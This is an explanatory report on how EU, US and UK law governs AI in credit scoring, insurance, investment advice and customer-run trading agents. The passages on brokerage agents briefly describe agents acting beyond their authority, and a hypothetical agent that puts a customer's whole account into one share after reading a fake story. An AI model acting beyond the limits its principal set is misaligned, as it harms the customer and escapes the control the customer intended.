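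A good assessment might reveal that the model depends on three years of address history, which would disadvantage people who have just left a violent partner or moved from abroad. But Article 27 does not set an acceptable level of harm, so a bank could record the problem, add a complaints procedure and use the model anyway, although discrimination law might still prevent this.

### When a bank adapts a bought model

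A bank that builds a credit model for its own use is both provider and deployer. If it buys the model, it is normally only the deployer, but under Article 25 it can become the provider, with all the duties in the table, depending on what it does to the model.

A bank becomes the provider if it puts its own name on the system, although the bank and supplier may divide the duties differently by contract. It also becomes the provider if it makes a substantial modification, which is a change that the supplier did not plan for in its conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If the supplier planned for each lender to refit the model to its own customers, the bank can do so and remain a deployer. If the bank adds data on customers' grocery shopping, which the supplier never tested, it has probably become the provider.

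A bank can also become the provider by giving a system a new purpose. If it instructs a general-purpose chatbot to judge loan applications, the chatbot becomes high-risk, and the bank must document how the system works and what data went into it. The original supplier normally has to provide information and technical access, unless it clearly ruled out high-risk uses. A bank that ignored this restriction would take on the provider's duties without a right to the supplier's help.

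### How the Act fits with banking law

Banks already follow EU rules on governance, risk control and record-keeping, and some of this work also counts towards the Act's requirements. A bank that complies with its internal governance rules meets the Article 17 duty to run a quality management system, except for the parts on risk management, monitoring after launch and reporting serious incidents. Complying with the same rules also satisfies a bank's duty as a deployer to monitor the system. A bank can keep the logs and technical documents the Act requires with its existing records, and combine the Article 9 risk process with its existing one.

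The European Banking Authority (EBA) compared the Act with banking and payments law, focusing on credit scoring, and published a factsheet on 21 November 2025. According to Bird & Bird, it found no significant contradictions. The EBA expected that banks would need some effort to combine the two sets of rules, but saw no immediate need to issue new guidelines.

Hogan Lovells caution that this does not mean a bank that satisfies its prudential supervisor also satisfies the Act. The two bodies of law have different aims. A credit model might predict total losses almost perfectly while overstating the risk of lending to recent immigrants and understating it for everyone else. The errors would cancel out in the bank's total but still disadvantage the immigrants. Prudential validation could miss this bias, whereas Article 10 requires the provider to look for it.

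Under Article 74, national financial supervisors normally enforce the Act against the firms they regulate when a high-risk system is directly connected with a financial service. Banks therefore do not have to deal with a second authority that may know little about lending, and officials who already inspect credit models can also check them for compliance with the Act. A country may choose a different authority if it ensures coordination.

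A software company or credit bureau that is not a regulated financial institution, however, comes under a different market surveillance authority rather than the financial supervisor, even if every bank in the country uses its scores. The ECB considers enforcement of the Act to be outside its supervisory mandate, so for a large euro-area bank, the ECB approves the capital model while a national authority checks the credit score. That authority must pass on findings that may interest the ECB, which has asked for a clearer legal basis for sharing information in both directions, according to iason.

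### Insurance AI outside the high-risk list

Insurers use AI to price car and home insurance, handle claims and detect fraud, mostly outside point 5(c). On 6 August 2025 the EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, addressed an opinion to national supervisors on AI systems outside the Act's banned and high-risk categories (Actuarial Association of Europe, 2025). EIOPA (2025) describes the opinion as a clarification of existing insurance law, and DLA Piper's *EIOPA publishes opinion on AI governance and risk management* (2025) notes that it adds no new rules. The relevant laws are Solvency II, which covers insurers' capital and governance, the Insurance Distribution Directive, which covers how they treat customers, and the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers their technology.

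EIOPA wants each insurer to judge how risky an AI system is and match its controls to that risk. Relevant factors include how many customers the system affects, how sensitive its data are and how much autonomy it has. The controls cover fairness, data quality, records, explanations, human oversight, accuracy and security. For a motor-pricing model, an insurer might check whether postcodes stand in for ethnicity, keep enough records to reproduce any quote, and let staff correct a price that makes no sense.

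These expectations resemble Articles 9 to 15 but are more flexible. They require no conformity assessment, registration or fundamental rights assessment, and an insurer can argue that a simple system needs very little to meet them. But they cover many more systems, including the one that decides whether to pay for an operation, which point 5(c) does not cover. Two years after the opinion's publication, around August 2027, EIOPA plans to examine how supervisors have applied it.

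### The 2026 delay

The high-risk duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The law postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including credit and insurance, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts.

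The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) says in its preamble that late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities made compliance harder than expected. Standards matter because a provider that follows an official harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

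More than 110 European companies also lobbied for a two-year pause, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. The Commission first proposed that the duties start once standards were available, with December 2027 as the latest date for Annex III. Legislators chose fixed dates instead, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). Fixed dates give firms more certainty, but the duties could again take effect before the standards are ready.

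Finance Watch, a Brussels non-profit that campaigns on financial regulation, objected to the delay. Until December 2027, borrowers can rely on data protection and consumer credit law, but not on the Act's requirements for testing, documentation and oversight. The case for waiting is weaker for banks than for most industries, because banks already validate their models and the EBA found no serious conflict between the Act and their existing rules. Small software suppliers have a stronger case because they have no comparable governance to build on. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management, which is the duty where compliance with existing banking rules already counts the most.

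The Act also exempts many older systems. If a bank puts a credit model into service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties will apply only if the bank later makes significant changes to the model's design. For models also used in capital calculations, the European Commission would consider banking law's definition of a material change when judging what counts as significant. The rule avoids forcing firms to rebuild working systems, but it gives banks a reason to launch new models just before the deadline and then avoid redesigning them. Retraining a model on new data might not count as a design change, so an old system could stay exempt for years. Fewer systems should be exempt as banks replace their models, but the Act sets no general end date to the exemption for private firms.

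The Omnibus made several smaller changes that affect finance:

- Bias testing: deployers, and providers of systems that are not high-risk, may now use sensitive data such as ethnicity to find and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary. A motor insurer could use this permission to check its prices. The change does not oblige anyone to test for bias, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out.
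- Staff training: firms must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of it.
- Smaller firms: companies with fewer than 750 employees that meet certain financial limits get simpler paperwork and lower caps on fines, which will help some online lenders.
- Central enforcement: the Commission's AI Office gained exclusive supervision of many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. A bank that builds a scoring tool on another company's model does not fall into this group.

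Firms are also waiting for the final classification guidelines. The Commission was due to publish them by 2 February 2026 but released only a draft, on 19 May. It then extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*. It does not appear to have adopted the final version by early December. That version could still change the treatment of sole traders, capital models and document-reading agents. It will not be binding, and the EU's Court of Justice will have final authority over what Annex III covers.

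## Credit decisions: explanation, discrimination and human review

Until the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, EU borrowers refused credit because of a scoring model must rely on older laws. US borrowers also rely on older laws, as there is no comparable federal statute. In both places, lenders must explain a refusal and must not discriminate. EU lenders must often also have a person review the decision.

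The US rules come mainly from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements through Regulation B. In the EU, the rules on explanation and human review come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and a new Consumer Credit Directive, while separate equality laws ban discrimination.

### Reasons for a refusal in the United States

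A US lender that refuses a completed application must normally notify the applicant within 30 days. This adverse action notice must give the principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Under Regulation B, "you did not reach our minimum score" is not an adequate reason. The lender must name the factors it actually used that counted most against the applicant.

If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the credit bureau and disclose any score it relied on, along with the main factors that lowered the score. The applicant can get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors.

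The principal reasons are easy to find with a traditional scorecard. Suppose an applicant scores 560 points and needs 600. Compared with people who barely pass, the applicant gets 35 fewer points for card use (the share of credit limits spent), 15 fewer for length of credit history and 10 more for income. The lender reports card use first and credit history second.

Factors interact in a neural network. Lowering this applicant's card use might add 5 points, and a longer credit history might also add 5, but both changes together might add 40. The lender has to divide the extra 30 points between the two factors. Shapley values, a method from game theory, average each factor's effect over every possible order of changes. Each factor adds 5 points if it changes first and 35 if it changes second, so each gets 20. Other methods, or a different comparison group, can rank the reasons differently,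 and Regulation B does not prescribe a method for neural networks. Asking a language model why it refused someone is less reliable, because its answer may sound plausible without matching what drove the output.

The CFPB addressed such models in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2023), the circular barred lenders from using a "black box" that prevented them from identifying their specific reasons for a decision. In *Circular 2023-03* (2023), the CFPB added that lenders could not just tick the nearest reason on its sample form unless that reason was specific and one of the principal reasons for the decision. For example, a lender that cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped would probably have to give more detail than "purchasing history". Mogilnicki and Stein (2023), in *CFPB Circular On AI Credit Denials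 At Odds With Existing Law*, objected that the CFPB was going beyond the law.

In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including the 2022 circular, which gave the Bureau's view of how lenders' duty to give specific and accurate reasons applies to AI. Lenders still have that duty, because it is in the statute and Regulation B, and neither exempts complex models.

### Why a score can count as a decision in the EU

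Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Where the GDPR allows such decisions, Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Credit bureaus could argue that neither article applied to them, because they only supply scores and lenders make the decisions.

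The Court of Justice of the EU rejected that argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit bureau involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the bureau to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret.

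The Court held that a credit bureau's score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will pay their debts. The German court had found that banks refuse the loan in almost every case where the score is too low, so the score significantly affects the applicant. The Court also wanted to close the gap that would exist if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The bureau would then not have to explain its score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally does not know how the bureau calculated it.

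Such a score is therefore unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The ruling applies only if the lender draws strongly on the score, so a bank that combines the bureau's score with its own data and sends doubtful cases to an underwriter can argue that it is not covered.

### What counts as an explanation

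In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU ruled on how much a scoring company must explain. A mobile operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her credit as too weak. But the score and other information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her indicated very good credit. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the company to disclose its formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers.

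The Court of Justice ruled that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step satisfies this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judges suggested it could be enough to tell the applicant how far a change in their data would have changed the result. A company cannot avoid the duty by arguing that its model is too complicated.

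Explaining a refusal by identifying a change that would have reversed it suits neural networks fairly well. A lender can rerun the model with lower card use and report that the applicant would have passed if they had used 40 per cent of their credit card limits instead of 90. But many different changes could reverse a refusal, and some are useless to the applicant, such as being ten years older. The method also fails for an AI agent that may give different answers to the same application.

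Dun & Bradstreet had also refused to disclose more because its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company that makes this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. It also held that Austria could not keep a law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was involved.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

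A lender commits disparate treatment if it treats someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, for example by feeding an applicant's sex into the model or deliberately picking postcodes as a stand-in for race. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral-looking rule shuts out far more of one group than another without a good enough business reason, whether or not anyone intended it.

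Suppose a lender's model for student loans considers the default rate among former students of the applicant's college. The lender then tests a version without that factor:

| Model | Group A approved | Group B approved | B's rate as a share of A's |
|---|---|---|---|
| With college default rate | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 210 of 500 (42%) | 70% |
| Without it | 590 of 1,000 (59%) | 255 of 500 (51%) | 86% |

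US employment regulators treat a ratio below 80 per cent as a warning sign, and some lenders use the same threshold. The gap alone does not prove illegal discrimination, since group B may have lower incomes or more missed payments. Under a disparate impact test, the lender would have to justify the factor, for example by showing that it predicts defaults. The lender could still lose if another model served the same purpose with a smaller gap. If dropping the factor raised the default rate only from 3.0 to 3.1 per cent, the lender would struggle to defend the original model.

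Removing race from the data does not prevent racial gaps in credit decisions, because a model can infer much of the same information from colleges, addresses and shopping habits. Testing for these gaps is also difficult because Regulation B generally bars US lenders from asking about race outside mortgage lending. Lenders instead estimate it from surnames and addresses.

### The CFPB drops the effects test

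On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a final rule removing disparate impact, also called the "effects test", from Regulation B. The rule was to take effect on 21 July. *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Venable, calls it the most significant change to the regulation since its implementation.

The Bureau's argument rests on the statute's wording. ECOA bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, and the Bureau concluded that this phrase does not refer to an action's effects, according to KPMG (2026). The Bureau also noted that the Supreme Court has not held that every anti-discrimination law allows disparate impact claims, according to the law firm Winthrop & Weinstine (2026). The old Regulation B, however, cited the Act's legislative history as evidence that Congress intended an effects test. The National Consumer Law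 Center, an advocacy group, objects in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) that the rule severely weakens the Bureau's fair lending enforcement.

Applicants can bring their own suits against lenders, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) stresses that courts might not accept the CFPB's reading of ECOA. Since 2024, federal courts have not had to defer to an agency's view of an unclear statute. However, ECOA protects lenders that followed a CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down. Mortgage lenders face more risk because in 2015 the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act.

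The change matters more for machine learning than for human loan officers, because a prejudiced officer may leave evidence of intent, but there is usually no intent to find when a model approves 42 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of another. Lenders have also lost their main federal reason to look for a fairer model that works almost as well.

EU law still covers unintended discrimination. Its equality directives ban indirect discrimination based on race or sex in services, including credit, unless the lender can show that its method is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. National bodies also act against more obvious discrimination. In 2018 a Finnish tribunal barred a lender from using a scoring method that had denied credit to a man who would have received it if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker.

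### State laws

Several US states go further than the CFPB. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest paid $2.5 million to settle allegations by Massachusetts's attorney general that its AI underwriting disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. One disputed factor was the default rate at an applicant's college. In December 2025 New Jersey adopted rules that spell out disparate impact under its own civil rights law, which covers lending.

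Businesses must comply with California's rules on automated decisions, including lending decisions, by 1 January 2027. The rules require notice, an explanation on request and, in many cases, a way to opt out. But California's privacy law exempts data that federal financial privacy law covers, so the rules don't apply to much of the data banks hold on borrowers.

Colorado passed a broader AI statute in 2024 that includes duties to prevent discrimination, explain adverse decisions and offer an appeal, with human review where feasible. In 2025, legislators postponed its effective date from February to June 2026 amid pressure to narrow it, so lenders there need to check the current text.

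### Human review in the EU

When a lender relies on the contract or consent exception in Article 22, the applicant can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. These rights apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a lender can avoid them by having an employee make the final decision, provided the employee really considers the case.

The Consumer Credit Directive closes most of this gap. Member states had to pass the necessary laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026, as Regulation Tomorrow (2023) reported. The right to human intervention now applies whenever the creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, so it also covers decisions by a loan officer who relies on a score. The applicant can obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, respond to it, and ask the lender to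 review both the assessment and the decision.

The Directive covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, but not mortgages. According to the European Parliament's summary, lenders may not use sensitive data such as health or religion in these assessments, or treat social networks as an outside source of information. A lender cannot cancel a loan because its assessment was wrong, unless the borrower knowingly withheld or falsified information. Lenders therefore bear the losses from models that approve too many loans.

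In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a Digital Omnibus on data protection that would loosen Article 22. This proposal is separate from the law that delayed the AI Act. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that it would turn a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions.

Member states objected, and a compromise text described in an April note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), kept the prohibition but made the contract exception easier to use. Under that text, a lender could treat an automated decision as "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. A bank with plenty of underwriters could then refuse applicants automatically without their consent, although the applicants could still demand human intervention afterwards. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October. Parliament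 is expected to settle its own in February 2027, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), and the two will then negotiate. Article 22 stays as it is until they agree.

### One refused loan under both systems

Suppose a woman applies online for a personal loan of 10,000 dollars or euros. The lender's software buys her score from a credit bureau, estimates her chance of default at 12 per cent and refuses her because the lender's limit is 10 per cent. The bureau's file wrongly shows a missed payment.

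| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| What the lender must tell her | The principal reasons or how to get them, the bureau's name, the score and the main factors that lowered it | That it has refused her, that the assessment was automated, and how to contest it and get a human assessment |
| What she can ask for | A free copy of her credit report | Her data, and an explanation of the lender's assessment and the bureau's score |
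| What she can contest | Errors in the bureau's file, and illegal discrimination | Errors in the data, illegal discrimination, and the decision itself |
| Who must review the refusal | Nobody at the lender | A person at the lender |

Suppose a lender rejects an applicant whose credit report wrongly shows a missed payment. In the United States, the lender's notice lists the missed payment among the reasons. She gets her report, finds the error and disputes it, and the bureau must normally investigate within 30 days. After the correction, she has to apply again. In the EU, she can also have the file corrected, but she can send her proof straight to the lender and ask it to reconsider the same application.

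The US system works well for an applicant whose credit file wrongly records a missed payment, because she gets the reasons for the refusal without having to know about a right to explanation. It is much less help if she missed the payment while she was in hospital, so that the file is accurate but misleading, because no federal rule requires the lender to listen to her. An EU lender must let her explain and have a person review the decision. The reviewer may still refuse the loan, and probably will if they see only the same score. Even if she succeeds, other lenders that buy the same score may refuse her too, and she would have to make her case to each of them.

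## Investment advice and agents that act for customers

In lending, the lender runs the software that assesses applicants. Investors can now run their own software, because some US brokers let customers connect AI agents that trade in their accounts. Investment law sorts services into categories and imposes heavier duties the more a firm influences the customer's choices, but a single agent can perform services in every category within a few minutes.

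### Four services with different duties

| Service | What the firm does | Main duty in the EU | Main duty in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Gives facts or general comment | Be fair, clear and not misleading | Do not deceive |
| Personal recommendation | Advises a particular customer to buy, sell or hold an investment | Check that it suits the customer | Act in the customer's best interest (brokers) or as a fiduciary (advisers) |
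| Discretionary management | Chooses and makes trades for the customer | Check that they suit the customer | Act as a fiduciary |
| Execution | Carries out an order that the customer chose | Get the best available result | Get the best available result |

A chatbot that explains bond funds gives information. A robo-adviser usually picks and rebalances a whole portfolio, which is discretionary management. A customer's own trading agent is harder to classify. The broker only executes the agent's orders, as if the customer had placed them. But the agent chooses the trades, so the customer is getting something close to discretionary management, possibly from a company with no licence to provide it.

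A customer's conversation with an agent can move from one legal category to another without anything on her screen marking the change. Suppose a 58-year-old with €40,000 asks an agent what an index fund is, and it answers with information. She then gives her age, savings and retirement date and asks which fund to buy. The agent names one, which looks like a personal recommendation. When she tells it to buy €10,000 of that fund, it passes on her order. She then asks it to invest the other €30,000 as it sees fit, which is discretionary management.

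A disclaimer such as "this is not financial advice" is not enough to rule out a personal recommendation. Under EU law, a recommendation is personal if the firm presents it as suitable for the customer or bases it on her circumstances, as the agent did. MiFID II's definition of an investment firm gives the developer a better defence, because it covers only companies whose regular business includes providing investment services to others. A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot can argue that it is not in that business, though the argument gets weaker once the company connects the chatbot to brokerage accounts.

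### Suitability, best interest and fiduciary duty

MiFID II requires a firm to ask about a customer's knowledge and experience, finances, ability to bear losses, and goals before advising them or managing their money. Without that information, the firm may not recommend anything. Under Delegated Regulation 2017/565, the firm remains fully responsible for the assessment even if software does all of it.

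Brokers have to check much less when they only execute orders. If a customer orders ordinary shares on their own initiative, the broker can skip the checks as long as it warns them. For complex products such as derivatives, it must ask about the customer's knowledge and experience and warn those who have too little. This check does not work well for agents, because it tests the customer's knowledge when the agent is making the choice. A customer who passed a quiz on options three years ago may not know what the agent is buying.

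US law depends more on who gives the advice. Under the SEC's Regulation Best Interest, in force since June 2020, a broker that recommends an investment to a retail customer may not put its own interests first. It must disclose and manage conflicts, take reasonable care and have compliance procedures. The duty applies when the broker makes a recommendation, and the broker need not monitor the investment afterwards unless it agreed to. An investment adviser owes a fiduciary duty of care and loyalty for the whole relationship, and must either remove its conflicts or disclose them well enough for the client to give informed consent.

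These duties already apply to robo-advisers. In 2022 three Charles Schwab companies paid $187 million to settle SEC charges over a robo-adviser that kept part of each portfolio in cash. According to the SEC, Schwab set the amount of cash by how much it wanted to earn from it, but told customers that the amount came from a disciplined investment method. The SEC brought the case without a special rule on software.

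Robo-advisers built on language models would be harder to check. If a firm gave one the same customer profile 100 times, and it recommended a balanced fund 97 times and a fund that borrows to triple its bets three times, the model would be unsuitable for that customer even though it was nearly always right.

ESMA covered this kind of software in a statement on AI in retail investment services, published on 30 May 2024. The statement added no new duties, but ESMA expects firms to comply with all of MiFID II when they use AI, and holds their management responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them. ESMA warns of invented answers, biased training data and staff who rely too heavily on the output, and asks firms to check input data, test the results and keep records of how they use AI. The statement also covers staff who use public chatbots without their managers' knowledge.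 In March 2025 ESMA warned investors that public AI tools may give wrong or outdated information and that no regulator authorises these tools to give advice.

### The SEC's withdrawn rule on conflicts of interest

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on conflicts of interest in the software that brokers and advisers use with investors. Gary Gensler, then its chairman, worried about apps that learn which prompts make people trade. For example, a broker that earns money on every order might use a model to choose which share alerts each customer sees. If alerts about volatile shares bring in more orders, the model will send more of them. Regulation Best Interest covers an alert only if it counts as a recommendation, and many alerts probably don't.

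The proposal had four steps. A firm would have had to:

1. find every "covered technology" it used in dealing with investors, meaning any model, algorithm or similar method that predicts, guides or optimises investment behaviour or outcomes;
2. work out whether the technology took the firm's own interests into account;
3. decide whether this put the firm's interests ahead of the investor's;
4. eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect.

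Disclosing the conflict would not have been enough. The broker in the example could have stopped the model from optimising for orders, then checked that its alerts no longer favoured volatile shares.

Brokers, fund managers and the SEC's two Republican commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, objected that the definition was so broad it could cover a spreadsheet or a retirement calculator, and that firms might drop useful tools rather than review them all. They also complained that the rule duplicated existing duties and abandoned disclosure, on which US securities law has always relied. The complaint about breadth was strong, since a simple calculator rarely hides a conflict of interest. The defence of disclosure was weaker, because few customers could use a notice that a model "may consider the firm's revenue", and the firm itself may not know how much revenue affects the model's output.

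The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, under a new chairman, Paul Atkins. Reviving it would only partly address AI agents, because it covered technology that brokers and advisers use. It would probably have applied to an agent that a broker built, but not to one that a customer brought from elsewhere.

### Agents in brokerage accounts

Robinhood began letting customers hand their accounts to AI agents less than a month before lawmakers wrote to the SEC about it on 23 June 2026, according to Miczulski's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?*. *US Lawmakers Push SEC for Answers* reports that Coinbase launched a similar product and that agents on both platforms trade within limits the customer sets. A $2,000 limit, for example, caps the customer's loss, but the agent can still lose the full amount on something the customer would never have chosen.

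The letter came from seven Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, led by Bill Foster and Brad Sherman. Foster and Sherman (2026) point to brokers' disclaimers, which say that the brokers do not control, supervise, monitor or audit the agents. They expect agentic trading to spread from shares to options, crypto, event contracts and futures, and urge the SEC to return to the issues behind the 2023 proposal. Their 13 questions include:

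- whether the SEC formally approved any of these products;
- whether it requires limits on funding, positions or order size;
- whether a broker keeps all its usual duties when a customer uses an outside agent;
- when an agent's developer must register as a broker or adviser;
- whether agents trained on similar data might all trade the same way;
- whether Congress needs to pass new law.

The CFTC's chairman has raised similar questions about registration for derivatives. The lawmakers asked for answers by 31 July. The blog elmerdata.ai found no public reply by 13 August, and none appears to have followed. The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026) reports that in October the head of the SEC's investment management division told advisers not to wait for AI guidance. Advisers can act on that because they know what a fiduciary owes a client, but an agent's developer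 may not know whether it is an adviser.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body for US brokers, has published more on agents than the SEC has. It treats its rules as technology-neutral, and its annual oversight report first discussed the risks of agents in December 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). In the report's generative AI section, *GenAI*, FINRA asks firms to consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, where to require human approval, and how to track and restrict the agent's actions. FINRA's follow-up post, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, describes agents that devise trading strategies and carry them out. One of the risks FINRA identified is that agents may act beyond their authority, according to Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026).

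FINRA's next annual report, released on 7 December 2026, is more specific. It suggests that firms give agents narrow access, keep detailed logs, make clear who can shut an agent down, and keep agents out of trading, payment and account-modification systems (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). A quarter of member firms had told FINRA that they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier.

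These nonbinding suggestions are about agents that brokers deploy. A broker could follow all of them, keep its own agents away from its trading systems, and still accept orders from thousands of customers' agents. A broker's own agent might damage every account at the firm, while a customer's agent can reach only that customer's money, so there is some logic to treating them differently unless most of those customers use the same agent.

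### What the FCA's review found

Britain's FCA commissioned a review, led by its executive director Sheldon Mills, of how AI could change retail finance by 2030. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), published on 6 July 2026, found that only 9 per cent of UK consumers use traditional financial advice, while about 26 per cent trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for advice. Few of them realise that they will have no formal route to redress if that advice goes wrong. One in five adults is open to letting AI make financial decisions for them.

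Mills sorts AI by the human's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. At the "consultant" stage, the AI compares options and recommends one, and the customer decides. An "approver" authorises a transfer the AI has prepared, and an "observer" lets the AI move money within agreed limits and watches the results. One-off consent means less at the observer stage, where an agent may make thousands of small decisions and the customer may find out about a loss long after it happened.

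Mills considers the overall framework sound. The weak point is the regulatory perimeter, the boundary between activities that need FCA authorisation and those that don't. Regulated firms complain that the rules stop them from offering personalised help that unregulated chatbots give. Chatbot companies may start taking referral fees or selling placement in their answers, which would give them a financial interest in what customers buy.

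The review makes seven recommendations:

- secure and adapt the perimeter;
- strengthen coordination and oversight across the whole system;
- monitor the move to autonomous models and adapt the rules;
- expand the FCA's AI Lab, where firms test their systems;
- build the foundations for agentic finance, including a trusted protocol for agents;
- give FCA supervisors AI tools that can spot patterns across many firms;
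- develop a public-interest AI service that helps people manage their money.

The FCA committed to reviewing the perimeter within three to six months, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*, and is folding six of the recommendations into existing work, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). The FCA can explain where the perimeter lies, but it needs legislation to change it. In an interview reported in PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026), Mills argued that the FCA would need greater authority and asked the government to examine whether its rules should cover the use of large language models. In October, though, an FCA official, Sara Woodroffe, ruled out advocating legislative change, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative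 change on AI* (2026).

The FCA explained some of that on 24 November. Stan (2026) reports in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence* that companies that call themselves technology providers may still need authorisation if their agents move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the FCA also wants regulated firms to prepare for customers who act through agents. A firm should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has allowed it to do, and whether to accept payments it orders.

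### Personal responsibility under the senior managers regime

Britain also makes named people answerable for what a firm's AI does. The senior managers regime has applied to banks since 2016 and to most other authorised firms since 2019. Regulators must approve anyone who takes a senior management role, and each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can fine or ban the manager responsible for that area, but only if it proves that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

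Managers remain responsible for software their firm buys from a supplier. In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over the bank's failed move to a new computer system, which had locked customers out of their accounts. Abarca had not made sure that TSB properly supervised the supplier running the project. A manager responsible for a robo-adviser built on another company's language model should expect similar questions about who tested it and who could switch it off.

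Mills reports that no firm wanted to change this model of accountability, but many are unsure how to comply with it as they automate more. "Reasonable steps" is a flexible standard. It can require a manager to limit what a language model may do and to react quickly when it goes wrong, but it probably cannot require them to explain every output. The regime covers only authorised firms, so the FCA has no senior manager to hold responsible at an AI company that stays outside the regulatory perimeter.

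### Who answers for a bad trade

Suppose a US customer tells an agent to invest $20,000 carefully. The agent reads a fake news story, puts all the money into one small drug company and loses $12,000.

The customer bears the loss first, because brokerage agreements generally treat orders sent through a customer's authorised connection as the customer's own, and because the customer chose the agent. To get any money back, the customer has to show that someone else broke a duty to them.

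The broker is the easiest party to pursue, because US brokers must normally accept arbitration when a customer asks for it. But if the broker only executed the order, it had no duty to judge whether the trade was wise. If it promoted this agent or suggested the strategy, the customer could argue that it made a recommendation and that Regulation Best Interest applied. The broker's disclaimer could not waive its legal duties, because US securities law voids any contract term that does so.

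The agent's developer made the most important choices, such as letting the agent put a whole account into one share. If the developer was paid for tailored advice about securities, it looks like an investment adviser, which owes its clients a fiduciary duty. However, the Supreme Court held in *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979) that clients can sue under the Advisers Act to cancel the contract and recover their fees, but not their investment losses. The customer might get back a $20 monthly subscription but would need a state-law claim to recover the $12,000.

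Customers will find it hardest to recover losses from the company that supplied the underlying model. That company may have no contract with them, and courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses caused by carelessness. The EU's new product liability law, which covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026, compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data but not for investment losses.

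A British broker would run more risk than an American one. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a customer can sometimes cancel an agreement with an authorised firm and claim compensation if regulated work by an unlicensed person led to the agreement. In *Adams v Options* (2021), the Court of Appeal let a customer unwind a pension because an unlicensed introducer had advised him. A customer who opened a brokerage account on the advice of an unlicensed agent might try the same argument. A court can still uphold the agreement if that would be fair, and would consider whether the broker knew the agent was acting without a licence.

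In either country, the customer would also have to prove what went wrong. The broker's records show the order but not the fake story that led to it. The developer and the model supplier hold most of the evidence the customer would need, and they have the least reason to hand it over.

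## What the IMF and other international bodies have found and recommended

A customer whose AI agent loses money can rarely find out why it made the trade. Similarly, authorities that oversee the whole financial system know roughly how many firms use AI, but not how those firms' systems would behave together in a crisis.

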